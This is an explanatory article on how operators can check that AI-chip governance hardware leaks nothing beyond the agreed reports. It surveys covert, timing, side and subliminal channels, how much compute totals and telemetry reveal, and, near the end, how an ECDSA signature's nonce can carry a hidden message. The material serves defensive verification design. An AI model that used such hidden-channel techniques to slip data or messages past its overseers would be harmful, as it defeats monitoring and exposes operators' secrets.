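# How to Confirm That AI Governance Hardware Reports Only What Was Agreed

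## What governance hardware reports and what it could leak

AI governance hardware consists of circuits, firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) or attached devices that report on or restrict the use of an AI chip. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, does many multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of these chips or more to train a single model. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that can fill a terabyte for a large model. Anyone who obtains that file has the model without paying to train it.

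Chips can't be copied freely the way data and algorithms can, and a few firms design and make nearly all of the advanced ones. For these reasons, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, regard hardware as a promising place to check that developers follow the rules. But the chip that would do the reporting also handles the model weights, the training data and the developer's training techniques, so whoever runs it needs to know that the added hardware sends out only the agreed facts.

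### The main proposals

The simplest request is for the amount of computing a training run used. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). But Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators still depend on figures that developers report themselves. *Compute accounting* would replace those figures with readings from a meter, which has to count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to memory. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, already has counters for these quantities, but they exist for debugging and tuning, and users can reset counters of this kind. A secure version prevents users from tampering with the count and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The chip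 sends out a total, an identity and a signature, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key.

A *location check* needs almost no information about the chip's work. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a short delay shows that the chip is near, and several landmarks together narrow down the region. The chip sends only signed replies, but their timing could leak other information, and adding random delays to prevent this would interfere with the location measurement.

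An *operating licence* is a signed message that permits one particular chip to do a stated amount of work, so most of the information goes to the chip rather than from it. A meter on the chip counts down the allowance, and the chip stops or slows when it runs out. In one scheme that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1% of its performance. The hardware has to observe usage, as in compute accounting, but the operator has to send little more than a request for the next licence. The date of that request shows how quickly the chip used the last allowance.

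*Certificates of rule-keeping* require the most access. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It would read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, along with some of the chip's internal state, and combine its findings with those of guarantee processors on other chips. Outsiders would receive only a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". Other designs give this job to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The environment proves which software it runs through attestation, a statement signed by the chip about its identity, software or state.

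The device that reports the least may have access to the most information. A location check needs access to little more than a key, while a guarantee processor may handle every weight in the model to release a single yes or no. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the risk to confidentiality rises with the number of resources the monitoring can access, and that all such mechanisms "unavoidably introduce additional communications channels". Much of this hardware has yet to be built. In April 2026 Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term, but judged that on-chip metering and guarantee processors still required research and development.

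### The operator and the verifier

The operator is the firm or state that runs the AI chips and has secrets to protect. The verifier receives the reports and wants to know whether the operator is following the rules. In a domestic scheme, these may be a company and its regulator. Petrie and colleagues consider rival states, each unwilling to restrain its AI work without assurance that the other is doing the same.

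The subject here is the operator's fear that a device will report the agreed total correctly but also send out a key, a piece of training data or the fact that a new kind of model is under way. Most of the engineering effort in this field goes into the verifier's fear, which is that the operator will cheat by tampering with the meter, copying a chip's private key onto another chip in another country, or splitting a large training run among several data centres so that none of them looks large.

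Defences against a cheating operator tend to make it harder to rule out that the device is spying. Petrie and colleagues would seal the chip and its guarantee processor in an enclosure that wipes its secrets when anyone tries to open it. They would also encrypt outgoing data so that only the intended recipient, which may be a regulator, can read it. An operator could therefore be barred from opening its own hardware and unable to read the messages it forwards.

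Operators have some historical reason to worry about back doors. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a deliberate back door for government agencies. Objections over privacy and weak security kept it from being widely adopted. AI chips have drawn similar suspicion. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip while US legislators were proposing location checks in the Chip Security Act. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. The report may well be right about what the design requires, but it does not tell an operator what a particular chip contains. O'Gara and colleagues argue that leaks matter to verifiers too, because developers who expect their secrets to leak may speed up their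 work to stay ahead, which would accelerate a race the governance measure was meant to slow.

### The confinement problem and four kinds of channel

The computer scientist Butler Lampson first stated the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The service can do harm in two ways. It can fail to perform as advertised, which leaves the customer with the bad output as evidence, or it can pass the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing the second harm the confinement problem. Governance hardware corresponds to the service, and its operator corresponds to the customer.

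One of Lampson's examples closely resembles a compute report. A service has to send its owner a bill, and it can encode stolen data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the bill from a published specification, leaving the service only the right to refuse the job. Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it could not collect data in one run and release it in another. This condition is harder to apply to governance hardware, because a meter or a licence counter must remember its value, even across a power cut.

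Lampson used "covert" for only some of these paths, but a *covert channel* now usually means any path that carries information against the system's rules. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) built one between two Nvidia data-centre chips connected by NVLink, a high-speed link. Certain counters on the chips record the total traffic on a shared link, including traffic from other users' programs. A program on one chip can therefore signal by sending bursts of data over the link, and a program on another chip can read the signal from the counter, without the two programs exchanging messages.

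A *timing channel* carries information through the timing of events rather than the content of what is sent. Zhang and colleagues also built one of these, in which the sender either crowds the link or leaves it free, and the receiver measures how long its own transfers take. It carried about 70,000 bits per second with an error rate just under 5%, on chips from two older generations.

A *side channel* is an unintended physical or timing trace of a computation from which someone can infer secrets. It needs no accomplice inside the system, because the computation produces the trace as it runs. Zhang and colleagues could tell which of 18 programs another user was running, with about 98% accuracy, by watching link traffic. Power draw and electromagnetic emissions can be used in the same way. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which a consumer Nvidia chip running a language model gave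 off signals that could be observed in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. A monitoring device mounted next to the processor would be much better placed to observe such signals than a distant receiver. It could pick up a secret through a side channel and then send it out through a covert channel.

A *subliminal channel*, an idea from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, hides a message in the free choices made when producing a valid cryptographic output. Suppose a chip signs its daily compute total. Common signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one total has a vast number of valid signatures. A malicious chip can keep drawing random numbers until the last bit of the signature matches the next bit of a stolen key, which takes two tries on average. The signed report then leaks one bit of the key, even though the total is true and the signature verifies.

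### Who could plant a leak

The *designer* decides what circuits the chip contains, and a function hidden in the design will be in every copy. The *foundry*, the factory that turns the design into silicon, could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change that gives the chip a hidden function absent from the design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder both for an attacker to find the right place to interfere and for a defender to find a Trojan.

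Whoever signs the firmware keeps control over the chip's code for the life of the chip. The security module that CNAS sketched would block any chip without valid, current firmware, so users would have "no choice but to update" once somebody finds a flaw. Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory regular updates, for instance every three months. Updates are needed to fix known security flaws, but they also mean that an operator who examined the code in January may be running different code in April. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update that lacks approval from several international parties.

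A *later intruder*, who need not have helped make the device, could cause a leak even if the verifier is entirely honest. An outsider might exploit a bug in the monitoring processor to gain its access to the chip's traffic, or break into the agency that collects the reports. O'Gara and colleagues expect that agency to become a target because it collects them.

A planted sender also needs a receiver. This could be the verifier, which is entitled to the reports; a network provider, which can see when messages pass even if it cannot read them; or an agent near the building, who might pick up emissions. The operator has to work out who could be receiving information through each path out of the data centre.

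### Keys, weights and residual capacity

The harm a leak does depends first on its speed. The time an attacker needs is the size of the secret divided by the rate of the channel. A typical strong encryption key has 256 bits, and a terabyte of weights has 8 × 10^12 bits.

| Rate of the leak | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per day | 256 days | 22 billion years |
| 0.1 bit per second | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
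| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 70,000 bits per second | 4 milliseconds | 3.6 years |
| 1 billion bits per second | under a microsecond | 2.2 hours |

A channel that leaks 1 bit per second would expose the key in about four minutes, but the weights would be practically safe. Even a slow channel can leak keys and single facts. Revealing whether a training run has begun takes one bit, and revealing a choice of architecture that took a laboratory months to find might take a few dozen.

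These figures describe one channel, and a cluster may have 100,000 chips. If each chip leaked a different part of the file at 1 bit per second, and somebody collected all the parts, the full terabyte would be out in two and a half years. A limit per chip therefore has to be multiplied by the number of chips. A stolen key can also do far more harm than its length suggests. Petrie and colleagues propose that weights leave a device only in encrypted form, but an attacker who already holds the encrypted file needs only the key to read it. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its reports.

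An older American guide, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), draws the same contrast between two uses of a secure computer. In the first, the machine processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Leaking one image takes about 200 seconds, so 18 could leak in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide called this threat negligible. In the second, the machine generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bit per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide proposed a limit of 0.002 bit per second, one five-millionth of the rate tolerated in the first case.

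*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that length is only part of what makes model weights harder to steal through side channels than cryptographic keys. In simulations without measurement noise, an attacker watching a chip's power use needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key of the standard cipher AES. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards, 200,000 recordings were not enough to recover even a working approximation. With realistic noise, the network's first layer alone took more than ten million. Ciphers scramble their data thoroughly, which makes wrong guesses at the key easy to reject, while a neural network reduces the variety of its data from layer to layer and rounds away small differences. These results concern one family of attacks, and better ones may come.

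A useful report can't be guaranteed to leak nothing, even if an operator demands it. If the verifier could completely predict a report's content and timing, it would learn nothing from the report, and even a yes-or-no report can carry one bit chosen by someone else. Features that make communication reliable can also create leaks. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a secret process that confirms the receipt of messages from a less secret one. The secret process can signal by delaying its confirmations, but without them the sender never learns that a message was lost. Adding random failures to hide the signal also slows legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that designers can never entirely remove covert channels from practical high-assurance systems. Lampson had already described the easier option of accepting some leakage and limiting the amount.

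The operator therefore needs an upper bound, in advance, on the *residual capacity*, which is the number of bits per second, or per report, that could still leak after all countermeasures. Detecting a leak as it happens is unreliable. Gligor notes that a sender can encrypt what it leaks, and auditors then generally cannot tell from the record what was sent, or even whether it was information or noise. US evaluation criteria of the 1980s recommended eliminating channels above 0.1 bit per second where possible and limiting the rest to 1 bit per second. Gligor doubted that any fixed pair of numbers could be right without an analysis of what the system protects, and the examples of the satellite images and session keys support that view.

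A leak rate can also mislead when the secret is short. A channel's capacity is the limit of log₂N(t)/t as t goes to infinity, where N(t) is the number of distinguishable messages the channel allows within time t. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel on which the first bit takes one clock tick, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks. The capacity is zero because n/(2^n − 1) tends to zero, yet the channel delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. For short secrets, they add a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy.

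For a key, this means multiplying the residual rate by the time the key stays in use, and keeping the product well below the key's length. The margin is needed because a device that leaks 200 bits of a 256-bit key leaves only 56 bits to guess, and a purpose-built machine could already search all 2^56 possibilities in 1998.

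## How much the agreed report itself reveals

A device with no hidden functions can still reveal secrets, because the verifier can draw conclusions from the facts it is entitled to receive. Smart electricity meters have the same problem. They report a home's total consumption almost in real time, and software can identify individual appliances from that total. As *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) explains, the electricity company is both a legitimate user of the readings and a potential attacker. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data but doesn't limit what the intended recipient can infer from it.

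More advanced cryptography has the same limit. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves a claim to another, the verifier, without handing over the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states that the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data "beyond what the claim itself reveals". If the claim is an exact compute total, the proof does not hide the total or anything that follows from it.

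### Working back from a compute total

Developers often keep the size of a model secret, and a compute total can disclose it. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments of the training text. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs about C = 6ND operations. The European Commission's guidelines, which Sayssa (2025) quotes in *Training compute*, likewise describe training compute as "typically proportional" to parameters multiplied by training examples. A public rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives

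C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and therefore N = √(C/120).

If the device reports C = 10^26, the verifier can calculate that the model has about 0.9 trillion parameters and trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

The rule is only illustrative. Many developers train smaller models on more data because they are cheaper to run after training. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same total would imply about 0.4 trillion parameters. The formula also counts only the parameters the model uses for each token, which in many current models are a small fraction of all its parameters. Even so, the two estimates differ by only a little more than a factor of two, and a verifier who knows the developer's earlier models could narrow the range further.

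Because N depends on the square root of C, an imprecise total hides the model's size less than one might expect. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission accepts compute estimates within a 30% margin of error, but a 30% error in C changes the estimate of N by only about 15%.

A report that gives both training compute and the amount of training data can reveal a model's size without the rule of thumb about the ratio of data to model size. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form on which developers record both, among other things, to at least two significant figures. The form's examples are 2.4 × 10^25 operations and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 270 billion parameters. This calculation tells the EU's AI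 Office nothing new, since the form also asks for the number of parameters. But a scheme that left out the number of parameters to keep it secret would fail to protect it if the other two fields remained.

The same form has a field for the number of chip-days that each type of chip spent on the training run. Dividing the compute by the chip-days gives the speed the developer got from each chip. Comparing that speed with the chip's published maximum shows how efficient the developer's training software is, which competitors would like to know. An operator therefore has to examine all of a report's fields together, along with everything the verifier already knows.

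A series of reports can also reveal more than a single report, even if the meter does nothing but count correctly. If a meter reports its running total every day, the verifier can subtract yesterday's figure from today's to get the day's use. A sudden rise in daily use may mark the start of a training run, and a gap may mark a failure.

### What power readings and chip counters disclose

Some proposals would give the verifier raw measurements, such as a chip's power draw, rather than a summary such as a compute total, so that it can check what kind of work the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier then sorted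 the traces into training, inference (running a model without changing it) and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on models left out of its training data, compared with about 55% for always guessing the most common class.

Training leaves a distinctive trace because it has stages that inference lacks. Both pass data forward through the model, but training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update the easiest stage to recognise. It mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

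Recording the power less often gave little protection. The probe took about 10 million samples per second, and when Gargiulo and Kulp cut that rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The slowest rate they tested was still about 38,000 samples per second, so their results don't show how much a meter that reports once a minute would reveal.

Much slower readings can also be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took one reading per second from nine counters already built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and the amount of memory in use. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, a classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30. They attribute these results partly to training using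 about three times as much energy per token as inference, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. They did not determine how slow the sampling could become before the method failed. In both studies, some of the ways an operator could disguise one kind of work as another lowered the detection rate.

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "privacy-preserving" because the counters give no access to weights, training data or settings. That accurately describes what the counters measure, but a verifier may be able to infer more from them than whether a chip is training. Memory use is the clearest example. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Adding up the memory in use across the chips that run a model therefore gives a rough idea of the model's size, unless the software reserves all the memory in advance.

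Power and temperature readings can reveal more about a model's design. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) recorded both on an Nvidia A40 about seven times a second for two minutes, using a standard tool that needs no administrator rights. Its classifiers identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy. They could also determine the number of layers and the number of attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that relate the words of a text to one another. In a related test on a consumer chip, power draw rose in steps, and models with more layers produced more steps.

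These models were small, with at most a few billion parameters, and the classifiers chose among designs they had seen in training. A secret model spread over thousands of chips would be harder to identify. Still, both teams took their readings from the chip's own sensors, and the readings resemble those that Rahman and Tajdari propose to collect. When Chaudhuri and colleagues disclosed the problem to Nvidia, the company replied that telemetry should be off in security-sensitive uses. A governance scheme that relied on this telemetry would require operators to leave it on.

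The amount of data is also out of proportion to the verifier's question, which is only whether each chip is training. Nine counters read once a second on 10,000 chips produce nearly 8 billion readings a day. Rahman and Tajdari outline a system in which a signed channel carries this telemetry from the chip to the verifier.

### When a log of activity contains the text

Some operational records disclose the data itself. Many current language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains multiple sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A log of these selections contains no text. An engineer might collect it to see how evenly the work is spread across the chips, and a verifier might request it as evidence of which model was running.

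In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to turn such a log back into text. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 24 layers that selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer. They then trained a second network to predict the text from the recorded selections. On new passages of 32 tokens, this network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that considered each token on its own recovered 63.1%, so using the surrounding tokens accounted for much of the success.

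Each layer of the model can choose 4 experts out of 32 in 35,960 ways. One layer's selection can therefore carry up to log₂(35,960), or about 15.1 bits, and the selections from all 24 layers can carry up to 363. The model uses some combinations much more often than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp used the frequencies they observed to calculate a tighter upper limit of 206 bits per token. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes only 17.6 bits. Much of the 206 bits is repetition between layers or information about context, but there is ample room for the identity of the token.

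Replacing some of the logged selections with random ones made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. The experiment favoured the attacker, who saw all 24 layers and could train on logs from the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically test long passages or logs from a different model. Their method also needs each token's selections, which an hourly count of how often each expert ran would not contain. They recommend that operators treat logs of individual selections as no less sensitive than the text.

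### Coarser units and longer periods

*Data minimisation* means reporting the least information that still answers the verifier's question. That amount depends on the rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier does not need a reading every second to notice a project of that size. But Baker and colleagues also want to check that an operator's declared work adds up to the amount its chips could have done, and very coarse reports weaken that check.

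If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 reports its utilisation (how busy it is) once an hour as an 8-bit number, the cluster sends 10,000 × 24 × 8 = 1.92 million bits a day, or 57.6 million in a 30-day month. If the verifier needs to know only whether the cluster stayed under a limit that month, one bit is enough. The smaller report also leaves less room to hide other data. A single day of hourly reports could hold 7,500 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

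| Report from a cluster of 10,000 chips | Maximum bits in 30 days | What the verifier cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of each chip, every hour | 57,600,000 | Changes within an hour |
| Utilisation of each chip, every day | 2,400,000 | Changes within a day |
| Monthly total, to two significant figures | About 8 | Which chips did the work, and when |
| Monthly total, as one of eight ranges | 3 | Changes within a range |
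| Monthly yes or no | 1 | How close the total was to the limit |
| No report | 0 | What the chips did |

The figure of 8 bits assumes that the total can lie anywhere within three powers of ten. Two significant figures then allow 270 different values, and log₂(270) is about 8.1.

Arms control already uses coarse units. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, states declare plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain common organic chemicals. They give each site's approximate production only as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. A competitor who saw the declaration would learn little about the site's business. The ranges are acceptable partly because inspectors can also visit each of the larger sites up to twice a year to check that no banned chemicals are present.

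The European Commission sets the precision of reported figures according to who receives them. The AI Office can ask for training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities can ask only for the order of magnitude. National authorities see the number of parameters only as one of eight ranges, such as 15 to 50 billion. They could still combine these coarse figures with others to get a more precise estimate. If an authority learns that a model in that range trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, it can use C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is parameters and D is tokens, to place the compute between about 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 operations, which is narrower than the tenfold range that an order of magnitude alone would leave.

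Coarse units limit the verifier most when it has to add reports together. Suppose ten data centres each report a total between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Their combined total could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^27, so the verifier can't tell whether they jointly broke a limit of 3 × 10^26. An operator who wanted to avoid attention could also spread the work so that each site stayed just inside a lower range.

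Longer reporting periods hide the start, the interruptions and the daily rhythm of a training run, but they also delay the information the verifier needs. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, completes about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the limit is 10^26, the cluster needs ten months to reach it, so monthly reports leave the verifier time to respond. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could reach the limit within a month, and the verifier might find out only after the training run had ended. The reporting period must therefore shorten as clusters grow. A monthly total also combines training with all other work, so a verifier who cares only about training needs further evidence to separate them.

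### Yes-or-no answers and repeated questions

A threshold turns the total into a single answer, for instance whether the cluster did more than 10^26 operations. Something still has to measure the exact total and make the comparison, which is the job of devices that see secrets and release only a verdict. The answer carries at most one bit, and an honest answer usually carries less, because the verifier already has expectations. If the verifier thinks there is a probability p of a violation, it learns on average

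H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 1%, H is about 0.08 bits.

But the verifier loses any early warning, since an operator at 1% of the limit and one at 99% send the same answer. Mistakes also become harder to interpret. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training readings as training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips that did no training would have about 300 chips flagged at any moment. The verifier would have to ask follow-up questions, and the answers could disclose far more than the original verdicts. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring several flagged readings in a row, but the verifier would then miss short training runs.

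A verifier that can choose new questions can combine yes-or-no answers into a precise estimate. Suppose it knows that a total lies between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. It first asks whether the total is above 3.2 × 10^25, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, then keeps halving the remaining range in the same way. After five questions, the upper end of the range is only 24% above the lower end. After ten, the difference is 0.7%, which is more precise than a report to two significant figures. In general, k such answers can distinguish up to 2^k possibilities.

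Repeating a fixed question reveals less, but it still reveals something. Suppose a device reports each month whether the running total has passed 10^26 operations. The answer can change only once, from no to yes, so a year of reports has 13 possible sequences and carries at most 3.7 bits instead of 12. But the date of the change shows the pace of the work. If the answer changes in the fifth month, the operator has averaged between 2 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations a month.

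A verifier can also extract detail by asking overlapping questions. If it may ask for the total of any group of data centres, it can request the total for sites A, B and C, then the total for A and B, and subtract to find C. An agreement can prevent this by fixing the threshold, dates and groups in advance and having the device refuse any other question. The verifier then can't follow up a suspicion with a more specific question, so the parties might allow a few extra yes-or-no questions. Five a year would reveal at most five more bits, and both sides could agree to that number before the device goes into use.

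### Added noise

Another way to protect a report is to add random error to it. *Differential privacy* measures the protection this gives. A randomised reporting method A provides it at level ε if, for any two possible true values v and v′ and any set S of outputs,

Pr[A(v) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(v′) ∈ S].

This means no output is much more likely under one true value than under another, so the recipient can't infer much about the true value from the output. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

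Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, designed a version that Microsoft used on millions of Windows devices to collect statistics on how long people used their apps. Each device sends one random bit. If its true value is x, on a scale from 0 to m, it sends a 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

If AI chips used this method with ε = 1, an idle chip would send a 1 about 27% of the time and a fully busy chip about 73% of the time. One bit reveals little about the chip that sent it. Over many chips, the random errors largely cancel, and the verifier can estimate average utilisation by correcting for the known probabilities.

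Ding and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. With n devices, the estimate is within

(m/√(2n)) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(ln(2/δ))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 chips, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3 percentage points of utilisation. For 100 chips it is about 29 points, which is too imprecise for most purposes. Stronger privacy is also expensive: with ε = 0.1, even 10,000 chips leave an error of up to 27 points.

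The protection weakens with every report. If a device adds fresh noise each time, the factor e^ε grows to e^(Tε) after T reports. With ε = 1 and daily reports, it reaches about 10^13 after 30 days, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. The recipient can average the reports until the noise disappears. To deal with this, the Windows system chooses each device's random answers once and reuses them while the true value stays roughly the same. A change in the answer then shows that the value has changed, but not what it was or what it has become.

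This method suits a company that wants to know the average for millions of customers and doesn't need to know about any one of them. But an AI operator owns all the chips, and the average may be what it wants to hide. To protect the total, the device has to add noise to the total itself, where nothing cancels it out. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and the device adds noise with an average size of 10^25, drawn from a Laplace distribution, the standard choice. A training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would then appear under the limit about 18% of the time. Such noise may be tolerable if the verifier cares only about large violations.

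Adding noise also makes the report harder for the operator to check. An operator that keeps its own records can calculate what an honest device should send if there is no noise, but noise makes many different reports consistent with the same total, and a dishonest device could send a message by choosing among them. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the random numbers in a way that neither the device nor the verifier could influence.

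### Licences that flow only inward

The most thorough form of minimisation is a chip that reports nothing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an operating licence that chip makers could introduce through a firmware update. Each licence is numbered and allows the chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, and then stores the new number. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, about a week of operation at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

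This procedure does not require the chip to send the regulator any messages. The owner can email the regulator a list of chip identities to apply for licences, then carry the licences into a data centre that has no network connection. If the regulator issues licences on fixed dates regardless of use, it learns nothing about the chips' work even from the timing of the applications.

The verifier, however, knows only how long each chip was allowed to run, not whether it was training a model, serving customers or standing idle. Clock cycles measure running time, not useful work, so they cap operations only at the most the chip could perform in that time. An owner could also save up licences and keep working after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand attestation that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones, which would bring back the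 outgoing message. Licences could instead expire sooner, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back.

The chip also needs secure memory to record which licences it has used. Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this, so each licence would have to last longer. A chip without such memory would have to generate a request containing a new random number each time it started, and the regulator would have to sign that request.

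Stronger protection against tampering can make a chip send much more data. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. In the main design, every block generates its own 128-bit random number and waits for a licence that matches it. Together, the numbers come to about 10 kilobytes of output, which Petrie acknowledges may raise concerns about data exfiltration, especially in data centres with no outside connection.

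Those concerns look justified for a large cluster. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day. At that rate, if each chip sends 10 kilobytes per round, 100,000 chips would send 2 gigabytes a day. If malicious blocks replaced the random numbers with encrypted pieces of the model's weights, they could leak a terabyte in 500 days. An off-switch could therefore leak far more data than hourly utilisation reports, even though it is designed to report nothing about the chip's work.

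Petrie also sketches a block that uses a fixed identity and a counter instead of random numbers. The counter goes up by one for each licence. Petrie offers this variant because random number generators are hard to check, but it would also help with confidentiality, because the regulator could work out the next value without the block sending it. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses, which are memory cells that the chip can write only once. Writing them requires a high-voltage supply from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable that supply.

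## Messages hidden inside signed reports

A monthly yes-or-no report contains one bit, but the chip also has to sign it so that the verifier can tell it is genuine. A widely used type of signature is 512 bits long, and a malicious chip can hide a message in about half of them. Even a one-bit report therefore has room for a 256-bit encryption key.

### Missile silos and prisoners

The problem first came up in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would have reported "missile" or "no missile", and the Soviet Union would have built the part that authenticated the report.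 Identifying one silo in 1,000 takes only 10 bits, and Simmons noticed that the Soviet-built part could hide this information in the authentication data.

The United States never used the scheme, apparently because of its cost. Some details are doubtful, including whether the missile was the Minuteman. But governance hardware raises the same technical problem, because one party supplies a sealed device and the other has to let the device's signed messages out.

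In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) imagines two prisoners who want to plan an escape and a warden who agrees to carry their messages if he can read them. The prisoners authenticate each message because the warden might forge one. Each message can be authenticated in several valid ways, and the prisoners agree on a plan through their choice among them. The warden reads the text and finds nothing suspicious. With governance hardware, the operator is the warden, and the prisoners are a malicious chip and whoever receives its secrets.

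*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example of a hidden message. Suppose every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The warden carrying the message decrypts it and finds the text he expected, while the receiver reads a 0 or a 1 from which form arrived.

### Recovering the random number with the signing key

ECDSA, one of the most common signature schemes, works with points on a curve. Everyone knows a starting point G and a prime number q of about 2^256, which is how many different points one can reach by adding G to itself. Adding it k times gives the point kG. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from kG to k. The chip's private key is a number d, and its public key is the point dG. To sign a report, the chip condenses it into a number h, called a hash, and then takes three steps:

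1. It picks a random number k between 1 and q − 1.
2. It computes the point kG and derives a number r from the point's horizontal coordinate.
3. It computes s = (h + r × d)/k modulo q, which means that only remainders after division by q count.

The signature is the pair (r, s). Checking it takes only h and the public key. But anyone who also knows d can rearrange the third step to get

k = (h + r × d)/s modulo q.

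A malicious chip can therefore use a message as its "random" number k. In a toy version with q = 11, let d = 7 and h = 5. To send the number 3, the chip sets k = 3. Suppose step 2 gives r = 8. Then h + r × d = 61, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, so s = 6/3 = 2. The receiver calculates 6/2 = 3 to recover the message. With a real q, each signature carries about 256 bits. The chip would encrypt the message first so that k looks random. Otherwise a repeated message would produce a repeated r, which the operator could notice.

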